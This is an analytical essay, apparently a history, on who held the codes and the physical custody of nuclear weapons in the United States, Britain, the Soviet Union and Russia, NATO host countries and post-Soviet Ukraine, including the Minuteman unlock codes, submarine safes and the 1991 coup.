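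Custody depends much more on where the code is held than on its digits. Even if SAC had picked a random number and changed it every year, the code would have restrained crews no more than eight zeros did if they could send it by turning a switch. The two officers controlled both the missiles and the code, much like Wiesner's custodial officer with the combination in his pocket. When Rivet Save moved the code to the command posts, crews could no longer enable a missile by themselves, and the people at the command posts gained a veto.

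Before Rivet Save, the main technical barrier to a launch by one rogue crew was the other crews in its squadron. Votes from two crews launch the missiles immediately, but Blair writes that one crew's vote can also launch them after a delay of at least thirty minutes if no other crew vetoes it. This allows a lone surviving crew to carry out an order after an attack. Since 1977, a lone crew has also needed the unlock code.

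The Air Force's denial, as quoted, concerns only the number and does not contradict SAC's history. Blair complains that the Air Force also told Congress that crews in the 1970s had to receive a code before launch, without mentioning that this requirement began in 1977.

Blair gave two different explanations for the change. In 2004 he linked it to his own campaign, which included a 1977 article with Garry Brewer about terrorists seizing launch centres. In 2015, drawing on SAC's history, he said SAC had wanted to save money by employing fewer launch officers. Those who remained would be on duty more often, so SAC decided to let one member of each crew sleep during a shift. That would have left only one officer awake, with everything needed to enable the missiles, so the code could no longer stay with the crew. Blair adds that crews had already been sleeping on duty for years.

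The second explanation is more convincing, because it comes from SAC's own records and because planning new panels for every launch centre probably took longer than the few months that followed the article. It also casts doubt on how much SAC feared a code held elsewhere. If its planners had believed that such a code would leave the missiles useless in a war, saving on crews would have been a poor reason to accept one.

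Holland, a retired admiral, gives a similar account with an earlier date, in which the Air Force also accepted a lock as a substitute for people. He writes in the Naval Submarine League's *On Crimson Tide* that the Air Force chose locks for Minuteman when it reduced its launch crews to two men, from four on the older Titan missile. As he understood it, nobody outside the Air Force had pressed for the locks, which seems to conflict with McNamara's memory. Holland learned of the reasoning years later and may have merged two decisions.

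### Was the Minuteman lock a PAL?

Steven Bellovin, a computer security researcher who has studied permissive action links (PALs), thought Blair had confused two kinds of lock. *The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004) explains that a PAL is inside the weapon, behind a tamper-resistant barrier, whereas other "use control systems" act on the missile or aircraft that carries it. The Minuteman lock acted on the missile, so it could stop a crew from launching but would not have protected a warhead that someone had removed from its missile.

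Bellovin is right about the terms, and Blair's 2004 column calls the Minuteman locks PALs. The distinction mattered in practice on SAC's bombers. Blair writes that their bombs had working PALs in storage. When crews loaded the bombs onto alert aircraft, they set the PALs to zero and relied on a coded cockpit switch that controlled the bomb bay. But the distinction doesn't affect the argument about custody, because neither kind of lock restrains people who already have the code.

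Bellovin also claims that PALs had nothing to do with American launch officers. He says they were meant to keep control of weapons held by allies and to protect weapons near the West German border that an invading army might capture. This claim is too strong for 1962, because Wiesner's purposes for the locks included preventing unauthorized use by American troops. However, Kennedy's order dealt with weapons assigned to NATO, so it did not cover missile crews in Montana.

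Bellovin wasn't surprised by the all-zero codes, because the Pentagon was very worried that a faulty lock or procedure might prevent it from using its weapons. But he concluded that Blair, not the Pentagon, was right about the danger to the silos.

### The Navy's many hands

US ballistic missile submarines carried no such lock until 1997. In an article for the Naval Submarine League, retired captain Mel Lyman explains that submarine officers had argued successfully for years that a PAL was unnecessary because launching a missile is complicated and requires many people.

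John Weinstein, who worked for the Navy Department in the 1980s, lists the safeguards of the time in another article for the Naval Submarine League. A two-man team controlled the keys to the system that prepared the missiles for firing. Only the captain could get the launcher keys, and only the weapons officer controlled the firing key. The captain, the executive officer and the two-man team each had to verify the order, and the captain could stop the launch at any point.

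The captain and the executive officer then announced the order separately, one over the loudspeakers and the other by telephone. According to Lyman, the weapons crew had to hear both before they could act, and the Navy never used the real wording in drills. These rules made it very hard for a captain to launch alone. They offered less protection if several senior officers agreed to launch without an order, because much of the crew relied on those officers to confirm that an order was genuine.

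Some officers took the demand for locks as an insult. In a letter to the Naval Submarine League from about 1987, Jerry Miller complained that critics didn't understand the term "special trust and confidence". He also feared that PALs would make Trident missiles less reliable and so reduce their role in deterrence. He wrote that this would harm the cause of peace "or the Navy's role in the events of the future". He had already pointed out that a more successful weapon gets a larger share of the defence budget.

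Miller thought the effect of PALs on Trident "could stand some good analysis" and suggested a few young lieutenants might do it. He evidently didn't believe anyone had yet measured the loss of reliability he feared. Holland was suspicious of the critics, writing that the first people to question the Navy's safeguards, in the late 1970s, were advocates of land-based missiles, who competed with the Navy for money.

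### A safe that needs a message

In 1992 a commission led by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador, reviewed the safeguards on all US nuclear weapons and recommended that submarines be unable to launch without something from outside the vessel. The Department of Defense's *DOD Review Recommends Reduction in Nuclear Force* (1994), which announced the results of the Clinton administration's Nuclear Posture Review, called for coded control devices on every nuclear weapon system, including submarines, by 1997. It also recommended better devices for Minuteman missiles and B-52 bombers.

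The Navy installed its system in the summer of 1997 and had it fully working by 1 October. The missiles and warheads have no lock. Lyman describes a safe on board that holds a key the captain needs for a launch. The crew works out the safe's combination from a value in the emergency action message. A team on shore sets the combination, working in two groups that each know only half, and the National Security Agency helped devise the process.

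The Navy insisted that the system must not delay a launch, lengthen the message or make the missiles less reliable. The safe therefore has two locks with the same combination, and either lock can open it. Lyman reports that the system worked as designed in exercises and test launches during its first year or so. He managed a weapons safety programme, so he was not a neutral judge. But if he is right, the Navy had found a way to add an outside code without the loss of reliability that Miller feared.

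Lyman says that the commission dismissed the idea of a rogue submarine crew as a fallacy. It wanted the lock for two other reasons. With the Cold War over, the submarines could be slightly less ready to fire. The combination would also give the captain a second proof that an order was real, because different organizations make the authenticators and the combination and deliver them by separate routes, and only the top command posts have both.

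A second proof was useful because the Navy had reason to worry about false orders. Blair writes that a classified Pentagon investigation in the 1990s found that hackers could have taken over a radio station that sent launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy changed its procedures so that crews would not act immediately on an order that came without warning. The Air Force did not do the same for Minuteman crews because it feared that a surprise attack would destroy the missiles during the delay.

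### Britain's letters of last resort

British submarines carry the same Trident missiles without any such lock. John Gower, a retired rear admiral who was responsible for nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, writes in *United Kingdom* (2019) that the British system has no PALs, physical or electronic, and that each submarine sails with all the information it needs for a launch. UK Defence Journal's *Britain has full operational control over Trident* also reports that a launch needs no external codes.

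Gower attributes this to Britain's policy of "last resort". Each new prime minister writes a letter to every submarine captain, saying what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Nobody else knows what it says. A captain may open it only after a long process establishes that such an attack has probably taken place. If the letter orders retaliation, there may be nobody left ashore to send a code, so a lock that needed one would defeat the letter's purpose.

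In other circumstances, only the prime minister or a nominated deputy can order a launch, and two officers other than the captain must authenticate the message. The missiles are also normally at several days' notice to fire. But these rules work only if the crew follows them. A British crew has about as much technical ability to launch as American submariners had before 1997.

The British government was slow to discuss these controls. When Lord Kennet asked in 1995 whether British Trident submarines would have coded control devices, a minister replied that the government did not comment in detail on command and control, according to Hansard (1995), the record of Parliament. AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007) covers the Ministry of Defence's response to a BBC report that captains could in theory fire without a code from the prime minister's office. The government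 made the last-resort arrangements public in 2008.

According to the BBC producer Jones in *British nukes were protected by bike locks*, Royal Air Force crews armed their nuclear bombs by turning a bicycle lock key until the early days of Tony Blair's government. The military had resisted the civil service's proposals to fit PALs. The Daily Parker (2007), a blog, quotes the BBC on the Royal Navy's argument that it would be "invidious to suggest" that its officers might not be trustworthy. Like Miller's, that argument doesn't depend on the risk of losing communications with London.

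Lyman writes that because Britain had bought the Trident II system, the American lock could not affect any equipment the two navies shared. This may be partly why the Americans ended up with a safe.

### Could an enemy disarm the weapons by destroying the codes?

The military had good reason to worry about communications. Blair reports that declassified studies obtained by Schlosser concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill America's leaders and destroy the means of sending launch orders. Missiles from Soviet submarines off the coast could have landed in about six minutes, possibly before anyone had told the president. SAC kept a backup command post, called Looking Glass, in the air at all times. Blair, who served in its unit, says nobody there had much confidence that it would survive or could get an order through. An article published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1988)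 warned that accurate Soviet missiles could also destroy communications facilities without which American submarines would be useless.

If only a few headquarters hold the codes, an enemy might hope to disable a thousand missiles by destroying those headquarters. The crews would still have working missiles but no way to unlock them. In a crisis, the enemy's hope could encourage an attack that the missiles were supposed to deter, and the fear of losing the codes could push the president to fire first. On this view, a lock that prevents one unauthorized launch in peacetime might make a full nuclear war more likely.

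However, American crews may not fire without a valid order, whether or not their weapons have locks. The unlock code comes in the same message as the order, so a loyal crew that doesn't receive the code would have to hold fire anyway. The lock therefore adds little to the danger of lost communications, provided every command post that can send an order also has the codes. Weinstein, a supporter of the Navy, wrote that if Washington transmitted an order, it would reach the submarines. Any code in the message would have reached them too.

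The code could still be wrong, or the lock could jam. Tests and spare locks can reduce this risk, but nobody can test the whole system under nuclear attack. Weinstein cites two decades of almost unbroken contact with submarines on alert, and Gower says Britain has never failed to deliver a test firing message in more than fifty years, though both records come from peacetime.

A code held elsewhere also prevents a crew from retaliating on its own initiative after its government has been destroyed. An enemy's fear that crews might do this could help deter an attack. But American rules never gave crews that authority, so the Air Force and the Navy could not easily use this argument to defend local codes. Britain can make that argument, because the prime minister's letter may authorize a captain to fire when no further order can come.

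The best military argument for keeping codes with the crew is an argument for giving the crew authority in advance. Vipin Narang, a political scientist, writes in a report listed by the Institute for Security and Technology that every state hands somebody else the ability to use its weapons at some point, and that "the question is when". The United States now gives its missile crews that ability when it sends the order. Britain gives it to its submarine crews before they leave port, and has to trust them for the whole patrol.

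America's backup command posts reduce the chance that an attack will destroy every copy of the codes, but each post increases the number of officers who could send a convincing order.

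## How did the Soviet Union and Russia divide the codes from the warheads?

The Soviet Union gave its codes and its stored warheads to different organizations. The General Staff, which directs the armed forces, kept the unlock codes and would have sent them with any launch order. A separate branch of the Defence Ministry, the 12th Main Directorate, stored and guarded the warheads. The country's leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each had a briefcase for giving permission to launch, and the KGB, the security service, controlled the leader's telephone lines. Russia kept most of this arrangement but broke up the KGB.

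### Warheads in storage and warheads on missiles

For about the first decade, the industry that built Soviet nuclear weapons also stored and assembled them and delivered them to the troops. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that the 12th Main Directorate took over this work in 1958. The early missiles were on duty without warheads. If an order had come, the directorate's troops would have taken warheads out of storage, driven them to a meeting point and mounted them on the missiles.

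The directorate could therefore veto the use of most of the arsenal, although ships' crews took custody of nuclear torpedoes and missiles once these were on board. Soviet weapons had no coded locks at the time. Units compared the code in an order with one that the General Staff had sent them in advance, so the code served only to show that the order was genuine.

Podvig assigns the KGB no role in guarding the warheads, and its role in handling the codes is also uncertain. *The Plight of the Russian Military and Nuclear Control*, Blair's 1998 paper for a US commission on missile threats, lists "Code Control (KGB?)" in an outline of possible dangers.

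The directorate lost much of its veto when missiles became ready to fire at short notice. In the second half of the 1960s, the Soviet Union began putting such missiles in underground silos. Specialists mounted the warhead and handed the armed missile to its crew. Podvig says that locks similar to PALs came "much later" than the first codes but gives no date, so some crews may have had armed missiles without locks for years.

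Bombs and shorter-range missiles still depend on the directorate. Its troops keep custody of a bomb at an airbase until they load it on an aircraft that is ready to take off, according to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), which Podvig runs. The troops appear to meet shorter-range missile units away from their bases and mount the warheads there. The project's *Where the weapons are* (2017) explains that the stores at bases belonged to the armed services until 2009 and now all belong to the directorate. A naval or air force commander who wanted warheads without permission would now need help from troops outside his service.

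The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear weapons, 2025* estimates that Russia has about 4,309 warheads. There has been much recent construction at the directorate's sites. Army Recognition's *Russia modernizes five key nuclear bases* describes a suspected store in Kaliningrad where workers dug up a bunker in 2022, rebuilt it and buried it again. Outsiders don't know exactly what it holds. The directorate would also oversee any Russian warheads in Belarus, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Depot In Belarus Shows New Upgrades Possibly For Russian Nuclear Warhead Storage*.

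The guards' reliability is harder to judge. An undated guide from the Federation of American Scientists describes several layers of access that make it virtually impossible for an unauthorized person to reach a warhead. Those layers offer less protection against a disloyal guard, and Blair reported in 1998 that shortages of housing and food had demoralized the people who guarded the stockpile.

### From the briefcases to the missiles

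A Soviet launch needed two steps, permission and then the launch order. Podvig writes that in peacetime the equipment that fires the missiles physically cannot carry out a launch order. The leaders first have to send a "preliminary command", which connects the system so that an order can get through.

If the early-warning system reported an attack, the duty officer at the General Staff's command post would set up a conference call between the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Each has a briefcase, called Cheget, containing a terminal. If they agreed, they would use the terminals to send the preliminary command. The Soviet plan was then to wait for proof of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before ordering a launch.

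The General Staff's command post would write the order. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, the order would contain a code proving it was genuine, a code for the chosen type of strike and the codes that unlock the weapons. An American emergency action message also carries both proof and unlock codes. The General Staff's order would go down the chain of command, and through backup channels, to missile crews and to relay stations for submarines and bombers.

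Sources disagree on how many of the three leaders have to agree. Ryabikhin writes in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019) that permission requires codes from at least two briefcases. Blair wrote that permission from any one of the three was enough. Podvig says there is no reliable information about who must take part, but he thinks it "almost certain" that the Soviet leader could not order a launch alone.

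If Ryabikhin is right, permission requires two of the three officials, which protects civilian control less than it might seem. In 1991 the defence minister was a marshal and the chief of the General Staff was a general, so under this rule they could have given permission without the president.

A first strike needed an extra step because the equipment would not let anyone send a launch order until the early-warning system had reported an attack. If there was no attack, staff at the General Staff's command post would have to create a false report by hand, on orders from both the leader and the defence minister. According to the chapter, this let the military stop a leader who wanted to start a nuclear war alone. But the same staff also sent the codes, so the step did little to restrain the General Staff itself.

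Crews may not be able to stop a launch either. Blair claimed that the General Staff could fire land-based missiles by remote control from its war rooms, bypassing the crews, who would have no chance to refuse. Ryabikhin describes sending orders directly to the launchers as a feature of a newer system, whose first parts were due after 2016, so Blair may have overstated what was possible in 1998.

In the early 1980s, Soviet engineers also tested a link that would have let the political leaders fire some of the missiles themselves, without the General Staff. The leaders feared that American missiles in West Germany could kill them within minutes, and the link would have saved time. Blair considered such shortcuts extremely dangerous, but they would have given politicians directive power that officers otherwise held.

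### Codes released in advance

The Soviet Union also had to plan for an attack that killed its leaders before they could order a launch, so it built Perimeter, a system of rockets that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. The rockets would fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, broadcasting the launch order and the codes. Missiles in silos could then launch without any action by their crews.

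*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes a test on 13 November 1984. The General Staff sent a message from a mock war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow. The station passed a launch order to a rocket at a test site, and the rocket relayed it from space to a missile, which took off towards Kamchatka. The General Staff's message contained a part of the unlock codes that it normally kept to itself, and the radio station could not launch anything without that part.

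Blair, who had interviewed people who designed and ran the system, wrote that once the station had the missing part, it would launch the missiles automatically if it lost contact with the General Staff and detected nuclear explosions. Podvig disagrees, citing Soviet documents which show that the leadership considered an automatic mode in the 1980s but did not support it. He concludes that someone in the chain of command would still have had to decide whether to launch. His evidence seems better on this point, because the designers Blair spoke to may have described what they planned rather than what the military put into service. General Karakayev, who commanded the missile forces, confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was still in operation.

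Even without an automatic mode, some officers in a bunker could decide whether to launch. A reserve command post has its own codes, which it may use if the leader has given permission in advance, the equipment can no longer reach him, and sensors have detected nuclear explosions on national territory. Blair also cites a CIA report from the 1990s, which warned that the General Staff might have distributed unlock codes fairly widely among its alternative command posts and that some submarine crews might be able to launch on their own.

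### August 1991

On 18 August 1991, a group of senior Soviet officials put President Mikhail Gorbachev under house arrest at his holiday home in Crimea. In *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, Tsypkin (2004) translates testimony that Russian prosecutors later took from the officers responsible for Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase.

These officers belonged to the General Staff and took orders only from Gorbachev, but KGB guards controlled who entered and left the grounds. At 4.32 p.m. almost all of their communications failed. One radio telephone still worked, but after five o'clock nobody answered their calls on it. General Valentin Varennikov, one of the plotters, told the senior officer on duty that the lines were supposed to be off and would stay off for 24 hours. The officer asked the head of the KGB's bodyguards what was happening, who replied, "It's none of your business, keep on working."

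In Moscow, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev commanded the General Staff unit that connected the president to the nuclear forces. He learned of the failure soon after five. The next morning, a duty officer told him that a rock slide had damaged the cable. By then Boldyrev had heard about the coup on the radio and guessed that the rock slide story was false. He could not reach his men in Crimea by telephone until a deputy head of the KGB allowed the call. On his superior's orders, they brought the briefcase back to Moscow that evening in Gorbachev's plane, after someone erased the terminal's memory.

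The KGB ran the telephone lines and guarded the gate, so it needed no codes to stop the president from permitting a launch or objecting to one.

Witnesses disagreed about whether the Soviet Union could still have launched its missiles. Boldyrev testified that the whole command system was disabled without the president's terminal. Yuri Maslyukov, head of the commission that supervised the defence industry, said the General Staff could retaliate without the president. Both may have been right if Boldyrev meant the normal procedure and Maslyukov the reserve one. The chief prosecutor, Valentin Stepankov, concluded that the top generals and the KGB had controlled the weapons, according to The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?*.

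Two other briefcases remained. One belonged to the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, who supported the coup, and the other to the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev. Tsypkin says Moiseyev supported it too, but the Los Angeles Times (1991) made the same claim and printed a correction the next day. Under Ryabikhin's rule, these two briefcases would have been enough to give permission.

The coup plotters apparently never had the chance to use the nuclear briefcases. Tsypkin, relying on a 2003 book by Valery Yarynich, writes that operators in Moscow switched off the other two briefcases once Gorbachev's had disappeared. Moiseyev told an Italian newspaper soon after the coup that he had changed the codes himself, which made all three useless. The briefcases stopped working in both accounts, but the accounts differ on who disabled them. Moiseyev had an obvious reason to take the credit,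 since the coup had failed.

In the best-known story from those days, the commanders of the missile forces, the navy and the air force reportedly agreed to keep the plotters from sending commands to the nuclear forces. Tsypkin attributes this to "well-informed sources" and cites the memoirs of Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, the air force commander. Shaposhnikov had reason to present himself as an opponent of the coup, and Tsypkin cites no document or testimony from the other two commanders. It is also unclear whether the agreement would have worked, because the General Staff might not have needed the commanders if it could already fire missiles by remote control.

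Time's *Where Was the Black Box?* reported at the time that the plotters had held the release codes for 76 hours. That was probably an exaggeration, because they had taken only a device for giving permission to launch, and its memory was blank by the time it reached Moscow. Blair's later claim that Yazov and Moiseyev held the power to launch for three days is more plausible, but only if the General Staff's command post would have obeyed them without working briefcases.

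The plotters had named the vice-president, Gennady Yanaev, as Gorbachev's replacement. Tsypkin cites Blair's *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993) for the rule that a successor should receive a backup briefcase. Only the military could activate it, so the officers who ran the system in effect decided whose permission would count. There is no evidence that anyone activated it. Tsypkin thinks the generals did not want to give it to a man who was visibly drunk and might soon be out of power.

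Boris Yeltsin later broke up the KGB. By 2004, a protection service that answered only to the president controlled the bodyguards and the leadership's telephone lines. The president therefore no longer depends on the main security service to reach his generals.

### Could the General Staff act alone?

The table summarizes what each party could probably do. It assumes that Ryabikhin's rule of two briefcases is correct.

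| Who | Could they stop a launch? | Could they start one without the others? |
|---|---|---|
| President | Not if the other two leaders agree to it, except for a first strike | No, because the General Staff has to send the codes |
| Defence minister | Not if the other two leaders agree to it, except for a first strike | No, for the same reason |
| General Staff | Yes, by not sending the codes | Possibly, for missiles that already have warheads |
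| 12th Main Directorate | Only for weapons in storage | No, because it has no known access to the codes |
| Commanders and crews | Yes, unless the order bypasses them | No, unless they already have the codes |

Blair wrote in 1998 that the General Staff could start a missile attack "with or without the permission of political authorities" because it had direct access to the codes. An unnamed Western analyst had told The Moscow Times much the same in 1992.

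Podvig writes that the missiles can't respond to a launch order until they receive a preliminary command, which requires the national leadership's authorization. The unlock codes alone would therefore achieve nothing. Whether the General Staff could launch without the leaders depends on how the equipment recognizes their authorization. If it checks for a secret that only the leaders have, the General Staff needs at least some of them to take part, but if the General Staff sets or stores that secret, its officers could supply the authorization themselves. No public source settles this. If Moiseyev really did change the codes for all three briefcases, the General Staff controlled the permission codes as well as the unlock codes, and only discipline stopped its officers from using both.

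A secret launch would also need several people in the General Staff to cooperate, and officers further down might resist. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent about thirty missile-force command centres an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, because officers at the others recognized the mistake. They might have found it much harder to doubt a launch order with the correct codes.

Most of the public evidence comes from a few people who relied on one another. The 2001 chapter is based largely on Blair's work, and according to its notes, there is almost no information about the Russian system. On this limited evidence, the General Staff probably has latent command over missiles that are ready to fire, although no single officer in it does. It has much less power over stored weapons, because the 12th Main Directorate's troops would have to bring them out. American command posts also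 hold every code that an order needs. However, one person can lawfully order a launch in the United States, while in Russia it probably takes at least two.

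## Who controls a weapon when one state holds the codes and another the launcher?

The Soviet Union divided codes and warheads between organizations under one government, while NATO divided control between governments, at first without codes. By 1960, allied aircraft ready to take off at short notice carried American nuclear bombs, and American guards were supposed to stop the pilots from leaving without permission.

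Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress, toured the European sites early that year. On one runway, inspectors found a loaded aircraft with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When someone asked what he would do if the pilot suddenly took off, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

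The committee's staff worried most about Turkey. The National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, reports that the staff feared that leaders of an army coup might seize poorly protected weapons. They had heard that during Turkey's 1960 coup General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, had twice almost ordered all the weapons removed from the country. Norstad denied it and said there had only been a review of routine evacuation plans. The committee also feared that a host country might take the weapons to use them. A Turkish general had said at a cocktail party that NATO should start a preemptive war.

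Officials defended these arrangements partly by arguing that American personnel controlled access to the weapons. But according to a declassified memo published by the National Security Archive, "Allied forces could easily help themselves to the mated weapons" (those already joined to their launchers), and the United States had no effective plan to prevent this. A PAL would have prevented the pilot from arming the bomb, whatever the sentry did.

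### The missing locks of 1974

Kennedy's programme was supposed to be complete in August 1964. That July, the Department of Defense's *Letter to McGeorge Bundy from the Deputy Secretary of Defense* (1964) set out a modified schedule that ran to 1966. Ten years later, many weapons still had no PAL.

In July 1974 Greece's military junta organized a coup in Cyprus, and Turkey invaded the island. Greece and Turkey both belonged to NATO and hosted American nuclear weapons. In his memoir *At the Abyss* (2004), Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the air force, describes an armed quarrel between two allies that year. He writes that Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger learned during the quarrel that many tactical weapons had no PALs, and that some of the allies' commanders wanted those weapons. Reed doesn't name the countries, but they were almost certainly Greece and Turkey. Fitting the remaining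 locks took another two years.

An official U.S. Department of Defense history, *The Cyprus Crisis and Discord along NATO’s Southern Flank*, supports the idea that Schlesinger was worried. When Turkish troops landed, he ordered the US command in Europe to begin an operation involving aircraft in Greece and Turkey and surface-to-air missiles in Greece. Censors blacked out the description of the operation. The remaining text is consistent with an order to remove nuclear warheads from these aircraft and missiles, but doesn't prove there was one. Schlesinger then heard that the Turks were not cooperating fully.

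That week Greece, a US ally, also seized an American merchant ship that was towing ten barges of non-nuclear munitions. It unloaded the barges, including three meant for Turkey.

Secretary of State Henry Kissinger assured the British foreign secretary that the nuclear weapons in both countries "had been secured". The issue came up again in 1975, when Turkey closed American installations because Congress had cut off military aid to Turkey. According to the National Security Archive, Schlesinger proposed telling the Turkish government that there had been some "mistake" and then removing the weapons. General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that a couple of Turks had already wandered into what were presumably the storage areas. Under existing instructions, the American officer in charge of a site could decide for himself to start shooting if he lost contact with the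 outside. Brown wanted to change that, except in the case of an obvious raid.

Fifteen years after the committee's tour, American control still rested partly on a guard's willingness to shoot at allied soldiers. As late as 1981, about half the American nuclear weapons in Europe had only mechanical locks, which were originally meant as a stopgap.

### What each side of a dual key could do

Under a dual key, two states must each act before anyone can use a weapon. The Thor missiles in Britain are an early example. According to Kirtland Air Force Base, there were 60, divided among 20 Royal Air Force squadrons, and the first arrived in September 1958. The Americans had offered to man the sites themselves, but the Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom* explains that domestic political pressure made this hard for the British government to accept. British crews therefore operated the missiles.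 The warheads stayed under American control because the McMahon Act, an American law, required it.

An American detachment maintained and kept custody of the warheads and carried out American orders to release them, according to the Federation of American Scientists. If everyone followed the rules, neither government could launch alone, because the other could tell its own people to do nothing. But the missiles and warheads were close together, so British troops who overpowered the detachment would have had both.

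American officials worried much more about this in Turkey, which was due to receive Jupiter missiles. In 1959 Henry Owen, a State Department planner, warned that the missiles would give Turkey "more or less indefinitely continuing power to start general war". In 1961 the department asked Robert McNamara to make sure the Turks could not use them without American cooperation. He replied that the Pentagon was applying the best feasible controls, which probably included a two-key system. The Jupiters in Turkey still had no PALs during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Joint Chiefs evidently did not think a second key was enough, because on Kennedy's orders they told the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's permission.

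NATO had agreed on a general version of this arrangement in December 1957. The United States would store warheads in Europe and could transfer them to allied forces in a war. *No Annihilation Without Representation*, a history of how NATO planned to decide on nuclear use, points out that this created two vetoes. The Americans could refuse to transfer a warhead, and a European government could refuse to let its forces use it.

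NATO's nuclear sharing still works this way. American units guard bombs at European bases, and the American president must authorize any use. The host country supplies the aircraft and pilots, although some of those aircraft need American software to keep working. In 2019 the National Security Archive gave the number of American weapons at Incirlik, in Turkey, as 50.

A host state's veto depends on its role in delivering the weapon. If its own pilots are to drop the bomb, it can order them to stay on the ground. If American pilots fly the mission from the same base, the host can object to the use of its territory, but it has no control that would disable the bomb or the aircraft.

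The United States was unwilling to give anyone else advance authority to use its nuclear weapons. In the late 1960s, NATO considered placing atomic demolition munitions, or nuclear mines, in the mountains of eastern Turkey. Many allies disliked hosting weapons that they could use only on their own soil, but WMD Junction's *Turkey and the Backpack Bombs* reports that Ankara had no such concerns. Some NATO members argued that commanders needed advance authority to use such defensive weapons. Washington refused to grant it and never deployed the mines in Turkey.

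### Asking an ally and needing an ally

The United States has promised several allies that it would consult them before using nuclear weapons. Such a promise may have great political weight, but a president can still launch without consulting them.

The North Atlantic Treaty commits its members to little. They must consult when one of them feels threatened, but if an ally is attacked, each may take "such action as it deems necessary". Lester Pearson, Canada's foreign minister, suggested the slogan "No annihilation without consultation" in 1954. The allies spent much of the next decade trying to decide what consultation would involve. In 1962 NATO's secretary general proposed weighted voting, or a decision by a small group of members, but the United States accepted neither.

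Instead, the allies adopted the Athens Guidelines that May. If the Soviet Union attacked with nuclear weapons, there might be almost no chance to consult. If it launched a large conventional attack, the allies expected to consult. They agreed that a decision to use nuclear weapons would be "subject to prior consultation" only if the attack was smaller or more ambiguous. The commitment to consult was firmest where nuclear use was least likely to be urgent. The guidelines also didn't specify how the allies would reach a decision.

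In December 1962, Kennedy told the Danish foreign minister there was no logical reason for the decision to belong to the American president. Knight-Boyle quotes his explanation that "History had given him this power."

Some allies negotiated better terms individually. According to *No Annihilation Without Representation*, Britain had an understanding that the president and the prime minister would speak personally and reach a joint decision before certain forces used American nuclear weapons from British bases. This also covered American weapons that Dutch aircraft would carry from Britain. Italy had a dual key for its Jupiter missiles, asked for the same right over every nuclear weapon on its soil, and eventually succeeded. The resulting agreements appear in American files as "consent" agreements, so Italy may have gained only a promise, rather than a second key, for weapons in American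 hands. Canada was offered only "informal and exploratory" talks. West Germany's 1971 agreement with Britain required the prime minister to consult the chancellor before releasing British nuclear weapons stored in Germany, but not to obtain his agreement.

In 1983, when American cruise missiles were about to arrive in Britain, British ministers and officials discussed replacing "joint decision", which rested on a promise, with "joint control", which would have meant a dual key. They rejected the idea because it would imply that Britain had lost confidence in the Americans, and because Italy would then demand a dual key too. Britain kept joint decision but had no technical means of enforcing it.

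The host country may have had a cruder veto. The Americans planned to move the missiles out of their bases and fire them from other sites, which would require help from the national authorities. According to a 1985 US Senate report, this gave host countries "an effective potential veto". But the Americans could also have launched the missiles from inside the bases, so the veto would work only if they followed their preferred plan.

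Not every host wanted a veto. In the 1950s some Danish officials feared that if the public knew Denmark could influence the decision, they would face strong pressure to vote against nuclear use. West German officials wanted a say over weapons fired from or at their territory, but they also thought that a delay could leave more of their country in ruins, and that too many fingers on the "safety catch" would make the nuclear threat less credible. The West German concerns are a reasonable argument against a host's veto, though a much less persuasive one to a host that fears its ally will act too soon.

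### Ukraine's inherited missiles

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, nearly 30,000 nuclear weapons were spread across Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, according to *Inheriting the Bomb* (2023), VCDNP's account of the launch of a book by the historian Mariana Budjeryn. Ukraine had 176 intercontinental missiles on its territory, with their warheads and crews. Although it physically possessed far more weapons than any country that hosted American bombs, it couldn't launch them.

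The Soviet system never gave Kyiv any part in controlling these weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's review of Budjeryn's *Inheriting the Bomb*, Moscow ran them through a rigidly centralized command. To Ukrainians under Soviet rule, it was "as if there were none". After independence, the codes stayed with the General Staff in Moscow.

Kyiv's first gain was legal. An agreement that the former Soviet republics signed in Minsk on 30 December 1991 left the decision to use nuclear weapons with the Russian president, but required the consent of the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. This was legally stronger than most of the promises that America's allies had obtained, because it required consent and not just consultation. But it changed nothing technically, and the missiles would still have responded to the General Staff's codes without the Ukrainian president's consent.

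President Leonid Kravchuk also wanted a real way to block a launch from Ukrainian soil. In 1992 Ukraine claimed administrative control over the strategic forces there, which meant managing the people and bases but not the launch system. This control may still have helped, because crews loyal to Kyiv could have refused to carry out an order and perhaps disabled their missiles. But if Blair was right that the General Staff could launch land-based missiles remotely, the crews might have had no warning. Kyiv probably had some chance of blocking a launch but could not be sure of it.

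To fire the missiles, Ukraine would have needed the codes or its own launch system. The Washington Times (2023) writes that Ukraine never had independent operational control. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports Budjeryn's conclusion that keeping the weapons as a deterrent was never an option, because Ukraine lacked much of the necessary command and support infrastructure and couldn't afford to build it. Ukraine also depended on foreign governments for help.

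Budjeryn's case is convincing for Ukraine in the early 1990s, but it doesn't show that codes would have permanently prevented a richer country from using the missiles. Ukraine had a large missile industry, so it might eventually have replaced the control equipment. Maintaining the warheads would have been harder, because Russia had the factories that made and serviced them.

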